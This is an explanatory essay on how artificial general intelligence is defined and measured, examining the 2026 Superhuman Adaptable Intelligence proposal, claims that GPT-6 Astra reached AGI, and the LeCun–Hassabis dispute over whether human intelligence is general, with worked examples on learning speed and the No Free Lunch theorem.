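# Adaptability or human-level generality as the goal of AI research, and how to define intelligence without reference to humans

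## What human-level AI means and what a definition of intelligence must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match a person across most cognitive tasks. Researchers have long described it as the goal of their field, although they define it in different ways, and most definitions use humans as the measure. In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv proposed replacing AGI as the field's goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which puts learning new tasks ahead of matching people. Others have tried to define intelligence without mentioning humans, so that one scale could cover a person, a crow and a computer program.

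### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can work directly inside ordinary computer software. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI and that users could decide for themselves (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there". Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI had trained the model on Nvidia's chips, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial reason to say so.

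OpenAI president Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing, according to a report that Siegler (2026) passes on in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Asked whether OpenAI was making a formal declaration, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". At the same briefing, which Forlini (2026) covered in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, he said he had once expected a single big moment, but it came in bits and pieces. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

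In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that Huang's September post didn't mention this definition. No one has yet seen a single person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, build such a company.

The AGI Society, which promotes research on general intelligence, examined both claims a week after the launch. Its report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. The society therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed. The oldest is Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires a machine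 to do the jobs that people do for pay. In the Coffee Test, named after Steve Wozniak, a machine must make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house. A machine could pass one of these tests and fail another. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

The available results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers work done by typing commands into a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. It was also not entirely clear which system was being judged. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem,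 a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution had not yet been independently checked when the AGI Society wrote. A stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof, and OpenAI had used Astra to formalise and check it. The society therefore warned against crediting one model with the work of several.

How one reads this evidence depends on one's definition of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with language models, years before Astra. A reader who uses the definition in OpenAI's charter would want evidence about paid work, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that the launch materials left out GDPval, the company's benchmark for such work. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, used the standard of a well-educated adult and told Roytburg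 that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin had asked an older model, GPT-5.6, to move some playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it did so while he supervised it for three hours. One errand by an older model is little evidence about Astra, but it illustrates Halperin's standard, because a competent adult would not need the supervision.

### Human-like, human-level and general

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three ideas as one. A human-like system works through a problem the way people do, with similar steps and mistakes. A human-level system gets results as good as a person's, by any method. A general system can handle many kinds of task.

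Any of these can occur without the others. A program that psychologists write to reproduce children's subtraction errors is human-like if it works, but it is bad at subtraction and useless for anything else. A chess engine plays far above human level by examining millions of positions a second, which no person could do. Turing's game mostly tests likeness to humans, since the judge could identify a machine by how quickly it multiplied two long numbers.

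The same separation applies to systems with a wide range of abilities. In people, language is a distinct faculty. Brain damage can take away a person's ability to speak and understand language but leave them able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts this with Agüera y Arcas's view that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. If that is right, a model may do most of what people do while being organised very differently, so findings about what it can do don't establish how it is organised, or vice versa.

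Breadth and level of skill also vary independently, as two of Musser's examples show. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than anyone alive but can do nothing outside arithmetic. The first large language models were barely articulate, but they could attempt a letter, a translation or a riddle. Which of them is "closer to human" depends on whether one means breadth or level of skill. For this reason, a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind grades how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers.

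Everyday use of the term AGI again mixes generality with level of ability. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) or something about consciousness or a soul. The researchers who took up the term early on did not tie generality to the human level. They expected machines to pass that level, and one of them, Ben Goertzel, calls it "an arbitrary point".

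### Four choices behind every score

To measure intelligence, researchers have to decide which tasks count, how much weight each one gets, whether to score doing tasks or learning them, and what to compare the score with. Each of these decisions can depend on a reference to humans, and a definition that avoids that reference in one may still rely on it in another.

OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so its tasks are those people will pay for. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes its tasks from test batteries that psychologists built to isolate separate mental abilities in people. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up a list of ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and laughing at the right moments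 in a film. Neither of these last two sets would include a bat's skill at catching moths by echo, however much information processing it takes. The charter requires AI to outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work, whereas Forlini gives an OpenAI definition that covers all of it. A machine that did nine-tenths of the world's paid work better than people would meet the charter's definition but not the one Forlini gives.

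A definition of intelligence must also settle how much each task counts. Suppose one program scores 90 at bookkeeping and 30 at cooking, and another scores 50 and 80. With equal weights, the second program wins by 65 to 60. If bookkeeping counts three times as much as cooking, the first wins by 75 to 57.5, though neither program has changed. Marcus and Brundage weight their ten tasks equally and accept eight successes as strong evidence of generality, so a system may fail at any two. "Most economically valuable work" also depends on a weighting. One could count occupations, hours or wages, and wages depend on what people want and how rare a skill is among them.

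Definitions that sound alike can differ on the third choice, whether a system must already be able to do a task or only be able to learn it. Peter Voss, one of the researchers who brought the term AGI into use, recalls that he and his colleagues meant a machine that can learn to "reliably perform any cognitive task" that a competent person can, according to Fortune (2025). Because of the words "learn to", a system that starts with no knowledge of tax law and masters it in a month could meet Voss's definition, even though it would fail a performance test on the first day. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and still learn better, a standard that today's models do not meet.

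The Stratechery interviewer suggested to Brockman that AGI had to do with learning continuously, and wondered whether a model that merely writes notes to itself would count. Brockman considered the mechanism a detail. For him, it is enough that the system learns from its user and adapts, whether its memory is inside the network or in a scratchpad. But even a test of learning can have a time limit based on how fast humans learn. Another of Marcus and Brundage's tasks is to master a new video game within hours, which is roughly how long a person needs.

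Definitions that compare machines with people disagree about which people to use. The lowest of Google DeepMind's five levels, "Emerging", corresponds to an unskilled human. Voss uses a competent human as the standard, *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult, and other researchers require a machine to match any expert at every task. Fortune raises the question of who decides whether someone is competent.

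A test can leave individual people out of the comparison by measuring a system against a perfect score, or against the best that any system could do. Halperin would look at the economy instead. He argues that if investors expected AI to speed up growth, they would push up real interest rates, the return on lending after inflation, by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. An economy growing at 10% a year would then have real rates near 10%, and current rates are far below that. Interest rates are an unreliable test of a machine, though, because they reflect what investors believe and could stay low for some time after a very capable system appeared.

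### Agents, environments, rewards, priors and complexity

Attempts to make these choices without people rely on a few terms from computer science.

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it. A thermostat is a very simple agent that reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off. The environment is whatever the agent observes and acts in. For a program that has to find its way out of a maze, the environment is the maze. After each move, the program observes what is now in view, such as a wall or an opening, and it keeps moving until it gets out or runs out of time. Games and markets also fit this description, so a theorist can treat very different tasks as one kind of object.

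A reward is a number the environment returns to indicate how well the agent is doing. The maze might return 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. Whoever sets the rewards decides what counts as success. If they subtract a hundredth of a point for every step, a program that wanders to the exit no longer scores as well as one that goes straight there.

A prior is what a system knows or assumes before it meets a task. Suppose two programs each leave a maze in twenty moves on the first attempt, but one already had a map. Only the program without the map had to work anything out, so a measure of learning has to account for priors.

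Kolmogorov complexity measures how complicated an object is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a thousand digits that goes 010101 to the end has low complexity, because a one-line program can print "01" five hundred times. A thousand digits from coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, since the program would have to contain more or less the whole string. In symbols,

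K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

where x is the object, p is a program, and U is the reference machine, the computer or programming language that runs it. No procedure can work out K for every object, because there is no general way to tell whether a shorter program that is still running will ever finish and print x. A file compressor gives an upper limit, once one adds the length of the program that unpacks the file.

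Environments also have a complexity, which can be measured by the length of the shortest program that describes them. A maze with randomly placed walls takes a longer program to describe than a single straight corridor. Tasks can then be weighted by their simplicity, without anyone having to decide how much bookkeeping should count relative to cooking. However, program length depends on the programming language, which someone still has to choose.

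## The proposal to aim for superhuman adaptability

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues for replacing AGI with SAI. Its four authors, including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, posted it on 27 February.

The paper takes five positions, the last of which is that AI research should aim for SAI. The first four are that people mean different things by AGI, that human intelligence is specialised and seems general only to humans, that the usual definitions of AGI don't hold up, and that AI should specialise as well. The proposal doesn't depend on the claim that human intelligence is specialised. Someone who thinks the human mind is very general could still prefer a machine that learns fast to one that already matches a person.

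### The map of definitions

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* describes how the paper maps existing definitions of AGI on two axes. One axis separates learning a task from doing it. The other shows how many tasks a definition covers, from every possible task down to those with economic value.

Definitions that sound alike can differ widely on these axes. *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that grades skill and breadth separately (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), collects nine definitions of AGI. Murray Shanahan's AGI "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human", so his definition is about learning and covers human tasks. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel described a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically do, which covers much the same range but is about doing tasks rather than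 learning them. The definition in OpenAI's charter is also about doing, but covers only economically valuable work.

The emphasis on learning is much older than SAI. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, contrasts two early definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition was about machines performing tasks that would require intelligence in a person, while the other, a paraphrase of John McCarthy, was about machines doing tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which compares definitions from companies and researchers, also finds that adaptation and learning keep coming up in research traditions that otherwise disagree. SAI's novelty must therefore be in the details of its definition and metric.

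### Three criteria and a table of failures

Goldfeder and his co-authors judge each definition by three criteria. A definition is feasible if some system could meet it. It is consistent if it doesn't contradict itself, for example by calling an ability general and then limiting it to what people can do. It is assessable if someone could find out whether a system meets it.

The authors reject every definition of AGI in the paper's table. Definitions that require success at every possible task conflict with the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Those limited to human abilities are, in their view, not general. According to The Decoder, the authors found others, including those of OpenAI and of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, either impossible to measure or internally inconsistent.

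Two of the verdicts are hard to defend. The table lists the wording "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" twice, credited to different sources, and the authors fail it for a different reason each time. The phrase comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter. Morris and colleagues quote it, but they attribute it to OpenAI and criticise it. They point out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, and that a system capable of valuable work might still create no economic value because laws or public opinion keep it out of use.

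Both of the table's objections to the wording may be fair. Paid work is only part of what people can do, so a definition built on it is not fully general, and nobody has fixed the list of jobs or said what share of it counts as "most". If so, the objections apply to both entries. The duplicate barely weakens the broader claim that definitions of AGI conflict, but it suggests that a second team applying the three criteria to the same list could reach different verdicts.

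The other doubtful verdict concerns Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, allowing for what a system already knew and how much practice it had. The definition fails in the table only because he calls such intelligence general. Chollet had already addressed that objection. He treats generality as a matter of degree, relative to some range of tasks, and by "general" AI he means AI about as general as a person. He calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim for general intelligence in an absolute sense, and he describes the human intellect as highly specialised. The SAI paper takes much the same view of humans.

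If the word "general" is its only fault, Chollet's definition would meet all three criteria without that word. The authors accept that their definition is closest to his, but theirs requires systems to exceed humans, includes useful tasks that humans can't do, and measures speed instead of efficiency. SAI improves on existing definitions only if these changes are improvements.

### What SAI requires

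The paper formally defines SAI as "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. The metric is how quickly an agent acquires new skills and learns new tasks.

The paper's abstract defines SAI differently, as AI that can learn to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do". The formal definition includes unimportant human tasks too, because its condition about utility applies only to tasks that humans can't do. A system that could learn medicine, engineering and law to a higher standard than any person, but could never learn to whistle, would satisfy the abstract's definition if whistling is unimportant, but would fail the formal one.

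The authors say that SAI sidesteps the question of feasibility because it asks a system to adapt to tasks, rather than simply to do them. This only partly avoids the question, because if a system can learn to beat people at a task in some finite time, then a system that beats people at that task is possible. The only requirement it removes is that a system hold every skill at once. This does make the goal easier to meet, since a system could learn to cook, then overwrite that skill with carpentry, and still qualify.

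In other respects SAI is a stricter standard than the definitions it would replace. Morris and colleagues think their "Competent AGI" level fits most earlier definitions, and it requires a system to perform as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. SAI has to exceed humans at any task, and its definition doesn't exclude physical work. On some tasks, people can already reach the best possible result. Two careful players of noughts and crosses will always draw, so no machine can learn to play the game better than a careful person. A machine could play faster or use less energy, but the definition would have to include these as ways of exceeding humans.

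"Exceed humans" also doesn't specify which humans, and definitions of AGI differ on the same point. Although their own definition uses human baselines to decide which systems qualify, the authors reject Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence. They accept that human performance can be a useful reference early on. But they argue that systems improving through self-play or large-scale search can pass human performance without imitating people, so human baselines have little to do with reaching superhuman ability.

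The words "any task" in the definition bring back the breadth that the proposal was meant to remove. The paper argues that no single AI needs to master the whole human range, and its slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. But the definition describes a learner that could become either one. The specialists it produces may be narrow, but the learner has to be able to learn everything people can do and more. If the No Free Lunch theorem counts against a general-purpose AGI, it should also count against a general-purpose learner, since the theorem is about learning methods.

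Early readers understandably interpreted the proposal in different ways, given this gap between the slogan and the definition. Eric Siegel, a former Columbia professor who helps companies use machine learning, describes SAI in Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* as a return to specialised, narrow AI that takes on one task at a time. A post on Natnael Getahun's website, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence: Immediate Thoughts* (2026), agrees that humans are specialised but objects to building specialists first. It asks why one AI shouldn't do both protein folding and laundry if it is cheap and good at both. Under the formal definition, a single model that quickly learned both jobs, and everything else, would count as SAI, despite the claim in the paper's title that AI must specialise.

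### Useful to whom

For tasks outside the human domain, the definition depends on the word "utility", which was added to exclude an endless supply of pointless tasks. The paper openly leaves the term undefined. The possibilities it mentions include economic value and agreement within society, but it leaves the choice to others because it treats the question as largely separate from its argument.

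How utility is defined affects which systems qualify, though. For example, one system might be able to learn to detect a crack forming in a jet engine from ultrasound, and another to tell individual bats apart by their calls. If utility means market value, the first skill is useful and the second is barely useful, but a panel of zoologists might rank them the other way round.

In *Intelligence Is Not General. It Never Was*, a mostly sympathetic essay, Varlotta (2026) makes a similar objection, arguing that moving the difficulty from generality to utility relocates it without resolving it. The problem is worse if utility means economic value, which is also the basis of the OpenAI definition that the authors had already judged inadequate. SAI would then face the same questions about which work to count and how to treat skills that nobody pays for.

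Both of the paper's suggestions also depend on human judgement, since people set prices and reach agreements. Humans would decide which non-human tasks matter, as well as how good a system must be at human ones. Chollet openly accepts this. He thinks the value of one range of tasks over another is entirely subjective, and he chooses the human range because it is the only one researchers can currently assess meaningfully. The SAI paper calls for a wider range but doesn't say how to choose it.

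### A worked example of speed

Speed seems like the most practical part of the proposal. Siegel calls "adaptable" the "true gem in the acronym" because projects can measure and work on how quickly a system becomes good at a particular task. That measurement first requires someone to define what counts as "good" at the task.

Suppose three programs learn to identify birds from recordings of their songs. On the same test, a typical volunteer birdwatcher gets 70% right and the best expert gets 95%. If s(t) is a program's score after t hours of practice, then the time it needs to reach a pass mark m is

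T(m) = min { t : s(t) ≥ m }

The invented results are as follows.

| Program | Score before practice | Hours to reach 70% | Hours to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 2 | 40 |
| B | 0% | 6 | 15 |
| C | 96% | 0 | 0 |

When two learners' scores cross, whoever sets the pass mark can decide which of them is faster. With a pass mark of 70%, program A learns three times as fast as program B, but with a pass mark of 95%, B finishes 25 hours ahead of A. This is because A starts quickly and then improves slowly, while B does the opposite, and B's score overtakes A's at some point between the sixth and fifteenth hours.

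The paper's metric has no pass mark. One could take a mark from the definition and measure how long a system takes to exceed humans, but the winner would depend on which humans are used for comparison. A wins against a typical volunteer's score, while B wins if the mark is the best expert's score. For a task that no person can do, there is no human score, so someone has to set the mark another way.

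Program C needs no practice because its developers had already spent 1,000 hours training it on songs of the same species. By speed alone it beats both of the others, although it learned nothing during the comparison. If the earlier training time counts, C comes last by a wide margin. Chollet warns that with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like, and the score is then a poor measure of how well the system learns.

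Not all earlier training should count as cheating. The SAI paper favours self-supervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in unlabelled data, because the general knowledge it gains can make later tasks quicker to learn. If A had first trained on thousands of hours of street noise and music, most people would probably see that as fair preparation. Unlabelled recordings of birdsong would be a harder case. A measure of adaptability needs a rule for such cases, or at least a record of each system's earlier training, and the SAI metric includes neither.

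The example also leaves out the resources each system uses. If A practised on one processor and B on a hundred, B's 15 hours amount to 1,500 processor-hours, compared with A's 40. B reaches 95% sooner, but A uses less than a thirtieth of the computing. One could also count labelled recordings, since each takes up some of an expert's time. The SAI paper's closing discussion mentions speed and efficiency "under realistic resource constraints", but doesn't specify which resources or how much of each.

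Timing how long a system takes to adapt can also leave out human help. If an engineer spends a week adjusting B's settings before starting the timer, the engineer has done some of the adapting, and the 15 hours don't include it. To address this problem, Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes counting a system's hyperparameters, which are the settings that people have to choose for it, such as how large a step it takes each time it corrects an error. A system is more adaptive the fewer hyperparameters it needs, as long as it stays competitive across a diverse set of tasks. Kriuk accepts that every system still needs some.

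Counting settings is easier than measuring adaptability in general, but "competitive" and "diverse" still need definitions. Kriuk's count also leaves out learning speed, which the SAI metric measures without counting settings. A system with no settings might take a year to learn something that another learns in an hour.

### From one task to all of them

Timing how long a system takes to adapt to one task is much easier than judging it on "any task humans can do". The SAI paper treats testing skills one by one as hopeless, because the supply of possible skills never ends, and proposes measuring adaptation time instead. But researchers can only measure adaptation time on particular tasks, so they still have to choose a sample of tasks and decide how to combine the results.

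That matters more if a system can learn some things quickly and others slowly. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against placing intelligence on a single scale, and they expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. Their paper came out a few weeks before the SAI proposal and doesn't address it, but learning speed could be just as uneven. A system might learn a new board game in minutes but need a year to learn to fold a shirt, and its average learning speed wouldn't describe how fast it learned either one.

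Failure is also harder to establish for SAI than for a definition based on present ability. Morris and colleagues note that a system can be shown not to be an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. But a system that fails a task today might still learn it later, so without a time limit, no failure could rule it out as an SAI. Success is hard to confirm too, because there will always be human tasks that nobody has tried the system on.

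SAI does no better by the paper's own criteria than many of the definitions in the table. It is infeasible if read literally, because performance on some tasks has a ceiling. It also relies on a human yardstick, although the paper objects to them. It can be assessed only after someone specifies the pass mark, the tasks and the budget.

### Setting a goal before the metric is ready

One good reply is that a goal can guide research before anyone has finished the metric. Google DeepMind's work on AGI is a precedent. When Morris and colleagues proposed their levels of AGI in 2023, they deliberately offered no benchmark, because choosing the tasks was too complex and needed more points of view. The follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), lists the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, as a basis for measurement. Few people would say the earlier paper should have waited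 three years for this. Chollet, too, offered his definition as a useful "North Star" and said it was not the only valid one.

SAI can already give research some direction, even without an exact definition of utility. Suppose a laboratory can either pay for training data for fifty more tasks or work on a method that halves the practice needed for any new task. If the goal is a machine with a long list of human skills, the data may look like the better investment. A laboratory aiming at SAI would have good reason to choose the method.

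However, the same reply would also defend the definitions that the authors rejected. OpenAI's charter sets a direction too, towards systems that can do more paid work, without an agreed list of jobs. If an unfinished metric is acceptable for SAI, it can't be a reason to fail the charter. The authors could drop assessability as a test or apply it equally to every definition. Either way, the table no longer shows that SAI is the better definition, and the case for SAI then depends on whether aiming at faster learning leads to better research.

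An unfinished metric also causes problems when money and publicity depend on it. The makers of programs A and B could each claim to have built the faster learner, and both would be right by their own pass mark. Siegel welcomes the paper overall but doubts that a new buzzword will end the industry's hype, since "superhuman" and "intelligence" still suggest science fiction. He adds that the term is still appealing enough to attract investors and that LeCun's new start-up had just raised $1 billion. At least one author may therefore have an interest in how the idea is received, though that doesn't affect whether the definition works.

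The authors had not posted a revised version by June 2026, but most of the gaps look fixable. Testers could use tasks that developers haven't seen, set the pass mark in advance, and give each system the same limits on time, computing and examples. They could also publish what each system was trained on and how much people helped it, and report results for each task instead of one average. None of this requires a machine to beat a person, so the same test could compare two programs on a task that no human can do. The result would measure how efficiently a system turns knowledge and practice into skill, which is very close to the definition the authors rejected over the word "general".

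## Whether human intelligence is general

LeCun argued that human intelligence is specialised well before he and his co-authors proposed SAI. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "actually quite specialized" and AGI "kind of a misnomer". That December he repeated the claim more bluntly, and Demis Hassabis publicly objected.

### The exchange of December 2025

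LeCun said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his view that people use the term for human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. He called human generality an illusion. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that people are general "in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many problems nobody can imagine.

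His example was chess. "We suck," he said, because playing well means exploring a tree of moves and replies, and people are too slow and have too little memory for that.

Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every environment a computer could simulate. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from, but he called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He wrote that human brains and large AI models both qualify because they are "approximate Turing Machines". He was more impressed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

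A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Comparing people to Turing machines is reasonable, because a person with a pencil and enough paper can also run any program by following its instructions one at a time. But this can take a great deal of paper and time. If a chess program examines a million positions a second and a person needs a minute to work through each one by hand, the person would need almost two years without sleep to do what the program does in one second.

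Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors replied along these lines two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, but they think it wouldn't matter if it were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They also deny confusing generality with universality, because they think humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense.

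Another weakness in Hassabis's argument is that a laptop is also an approximate Turing machine. It can run any program that fits in its memory, but nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. Hassabis's claim was about learning, and working out the right program from examples is much harder than running one that someone else has written. To support his claim, he would need evidence about how people learn, which the comparison with a Turing machine doesn't provide.

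### What chess shows

The SAI paper asks whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is "actually any good at chess". It answers that he is good only by human standards, because a modern programmer can quite easily write a program that plays much better. LeCun makes the same point in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), using the example of a $30 gadget that can beat its owner.

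Chess is good evidence that human skill can fall far below what is possible, but it is poor evidence about how broad human abilities are. People can be generalists without being the best at every task, a point Fast Company attributes to LeCun's critics.

The two sides also disagree, without saying so, about whether tools count. LeCun's example has a person playing alone, from memory, while Hassabis's 747 is the work of thousands of people with workshops, computers and several generations of earlier aircraft. The same question affects another of the SAI paper's examples, echolocation. Many animals do it far better than unaided people, but people have built sonar that finds submarines. If tools count, the chess gadget is itself a human achievement, but excluding them means that people can do much less, and rules out much of what Hassabis admires.

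### The No Free Lunch theorem with three doors

Both men accept the No Free Lunch theorem but draw different conclusions from it. LeCun told Manyika that the theorem is why there can never be a completely general intelligence. David Wolpert proved a version for machine learning in 1996, which shows that every learner gets exactly half of the unseen cases right when its results are averaged equally over all possible yes-or-no problems.

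A small example shows why. Suppose a corridor has three doors, each either locked (L) or unlocked (U). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible arrangements. A learner tries the first two doors, then predicts whether the third is locked. Learner A always predicts that door 3 will match door 2, and learner B always predicts the opposite.

| Doors 1 and 2 | Arrangements still possible | A is right if it is | B is right if it is |
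|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | LLL or LLU | LLL | LLU |
| L, U | LUL or LUU | LUU | LUL |
| U, L | ULL or ULU | ULL | ULU |
| U, U | UUL or UUU | UUU | UUL |

Each learner is right in four of the eight arrangements. Any other learner would do equally well, because after it has tried two doors, two arrangements always remain and they differ on door 3, so any prediction will be right in one and wrong in the other. A learner that tosses a coin will also average four out of eight.

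The same reasoning works for larger problems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) considers n inputs with k possible answers each, which gives kⁿ functions, or complete sets of answers. After a learner has seen m of the answers, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions still fit. In the corridor, these numbers are 2³ = 8 and 2¹ = 2. Among the functions that still fit, every possible answer to an unseen input is equally common, so the learner has gained no information about which answer is correct.

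More memory or time wouldn't help, since the theorem doesn't depend on limited resources. Goldfeder and his co-authors also make a separate argument that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This argument works only if learning one task does little to help with the next.

A and B are no longer tied once some arrangements are more likely than others. "All locked" and "all unlocked" are simpler to describe than the other six arrangements, so suppose those two get a weight of 3 each and the others a weight of 1 each, for a total of 12. When the first two doors are both locked, LLL has three times the weight of LLU, so predicting "locked" is right 75% of the time. When the first two doors differ, the third is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. Overall, A is right with probability 8/12, or about 67%, and B with probability 4/12.

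The theorem does not require the weights to favour simple arrangements. In a building where the caretaker liked variety, B would do better. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that useful inference needs unequal weights, but the theory gives no guidance on how to choose them, so the choice is left to human designers. This is a modern form of a problem David Hume raised in the 18th century. People expect familiar patterns to continue because such patterns have continued before, which already assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

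### Why one learner can still do well at many things

A preference for simple patterns helps only if real problems have them. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that they do, and that problems in very different fields share much of the same structure. They conclude that the no free lunch theorem should not influence how people build real systems.

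The researchers began by checking whether real data look random. They trained neural networks to predict the labels in ordinary data sets, then used the predictions to compress the labels. For most of the tables they tried, and for two standard collections of small photographs, the compressed labels took up far less space than a plain list of them, which would almost never happen with random labels.

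Each field could still have its own kind of structure and need its own specialist. To test this, the researchers used convolutional networks, a design for images that LeCun pioneered, built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. They turned each row from tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into an image, with one pixel for each column. Neighbouring pixels had no special connection in these images, but the networks still predicted well. A general preference for simple rules explained almost all their success.

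LeCun described a similar case in people in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. He imagined cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information from the eye would still reach the brain, but nearby points in the scene would arrive far apart, and neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours. LeCun was certain the child would never see as well as other people. The experiment with tables doesn't contradict him, since the networks might have done better with a more suitable design. But it suggests that a learner built for one kind of problem can be useful on others.

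Goldblum and colleagues found a preference for simplicity in language models too. They gave GPT-3, an early large language model, sequences of numbers that came from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from (2 + i) × i as i counts up from zero. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Even untrained copies of the smaller GPT-2, with random settings, produced repetitive sequences much more often than coin tosses would.

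The researchers also questioned the usual practice of picking a small network when data are scarce and a large one when they are plentiful. They combined one of each and added a penalty for relying on the large network. The combination did well on both small and large collections of images. They also calculated that if a program chose among 100 million models by testing each on 20,000 examples, there would be a more than 99% probability that the winner's test score was within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. An automatic process could therefore choose a specialized model for each task, and that process would itself be a single learner that could handle a wide range of tasks.

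These results are strong evidence against using the theorem to rule out broad learners. They are weaker evidence about problems outside human experience, because people chose all the data sets and collected them to answer questions they already had. LeCun's claim is about problems that people can't imagine. He gave Fridman the example of a gas, which people describe by its temperature and pressure while ignoring how each molecule moves. The molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that people aren't "wired to perceive", and no collection of human data sets could rule that out.

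Goldblum and colleagues also point out that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, isn't a Turing machine even when it reasons step by step. This is because it does a bounded amount of computing for each input and can take in only a finite amount of text at once. Hassabis says such models approximate Turing machines, but how closely they do so depends on how much memory and computing they get.

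### Counting the functions people miss

In the same interview with Fridman, LeCun used a counting argument to try to show how specialised people are. If each of the million fibres in an optic nerve is either active or inactive, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions that assign yes or no to each pattern. LeCun said the visual cortex could compute only "a tiny, tiny" fraction of these functions.

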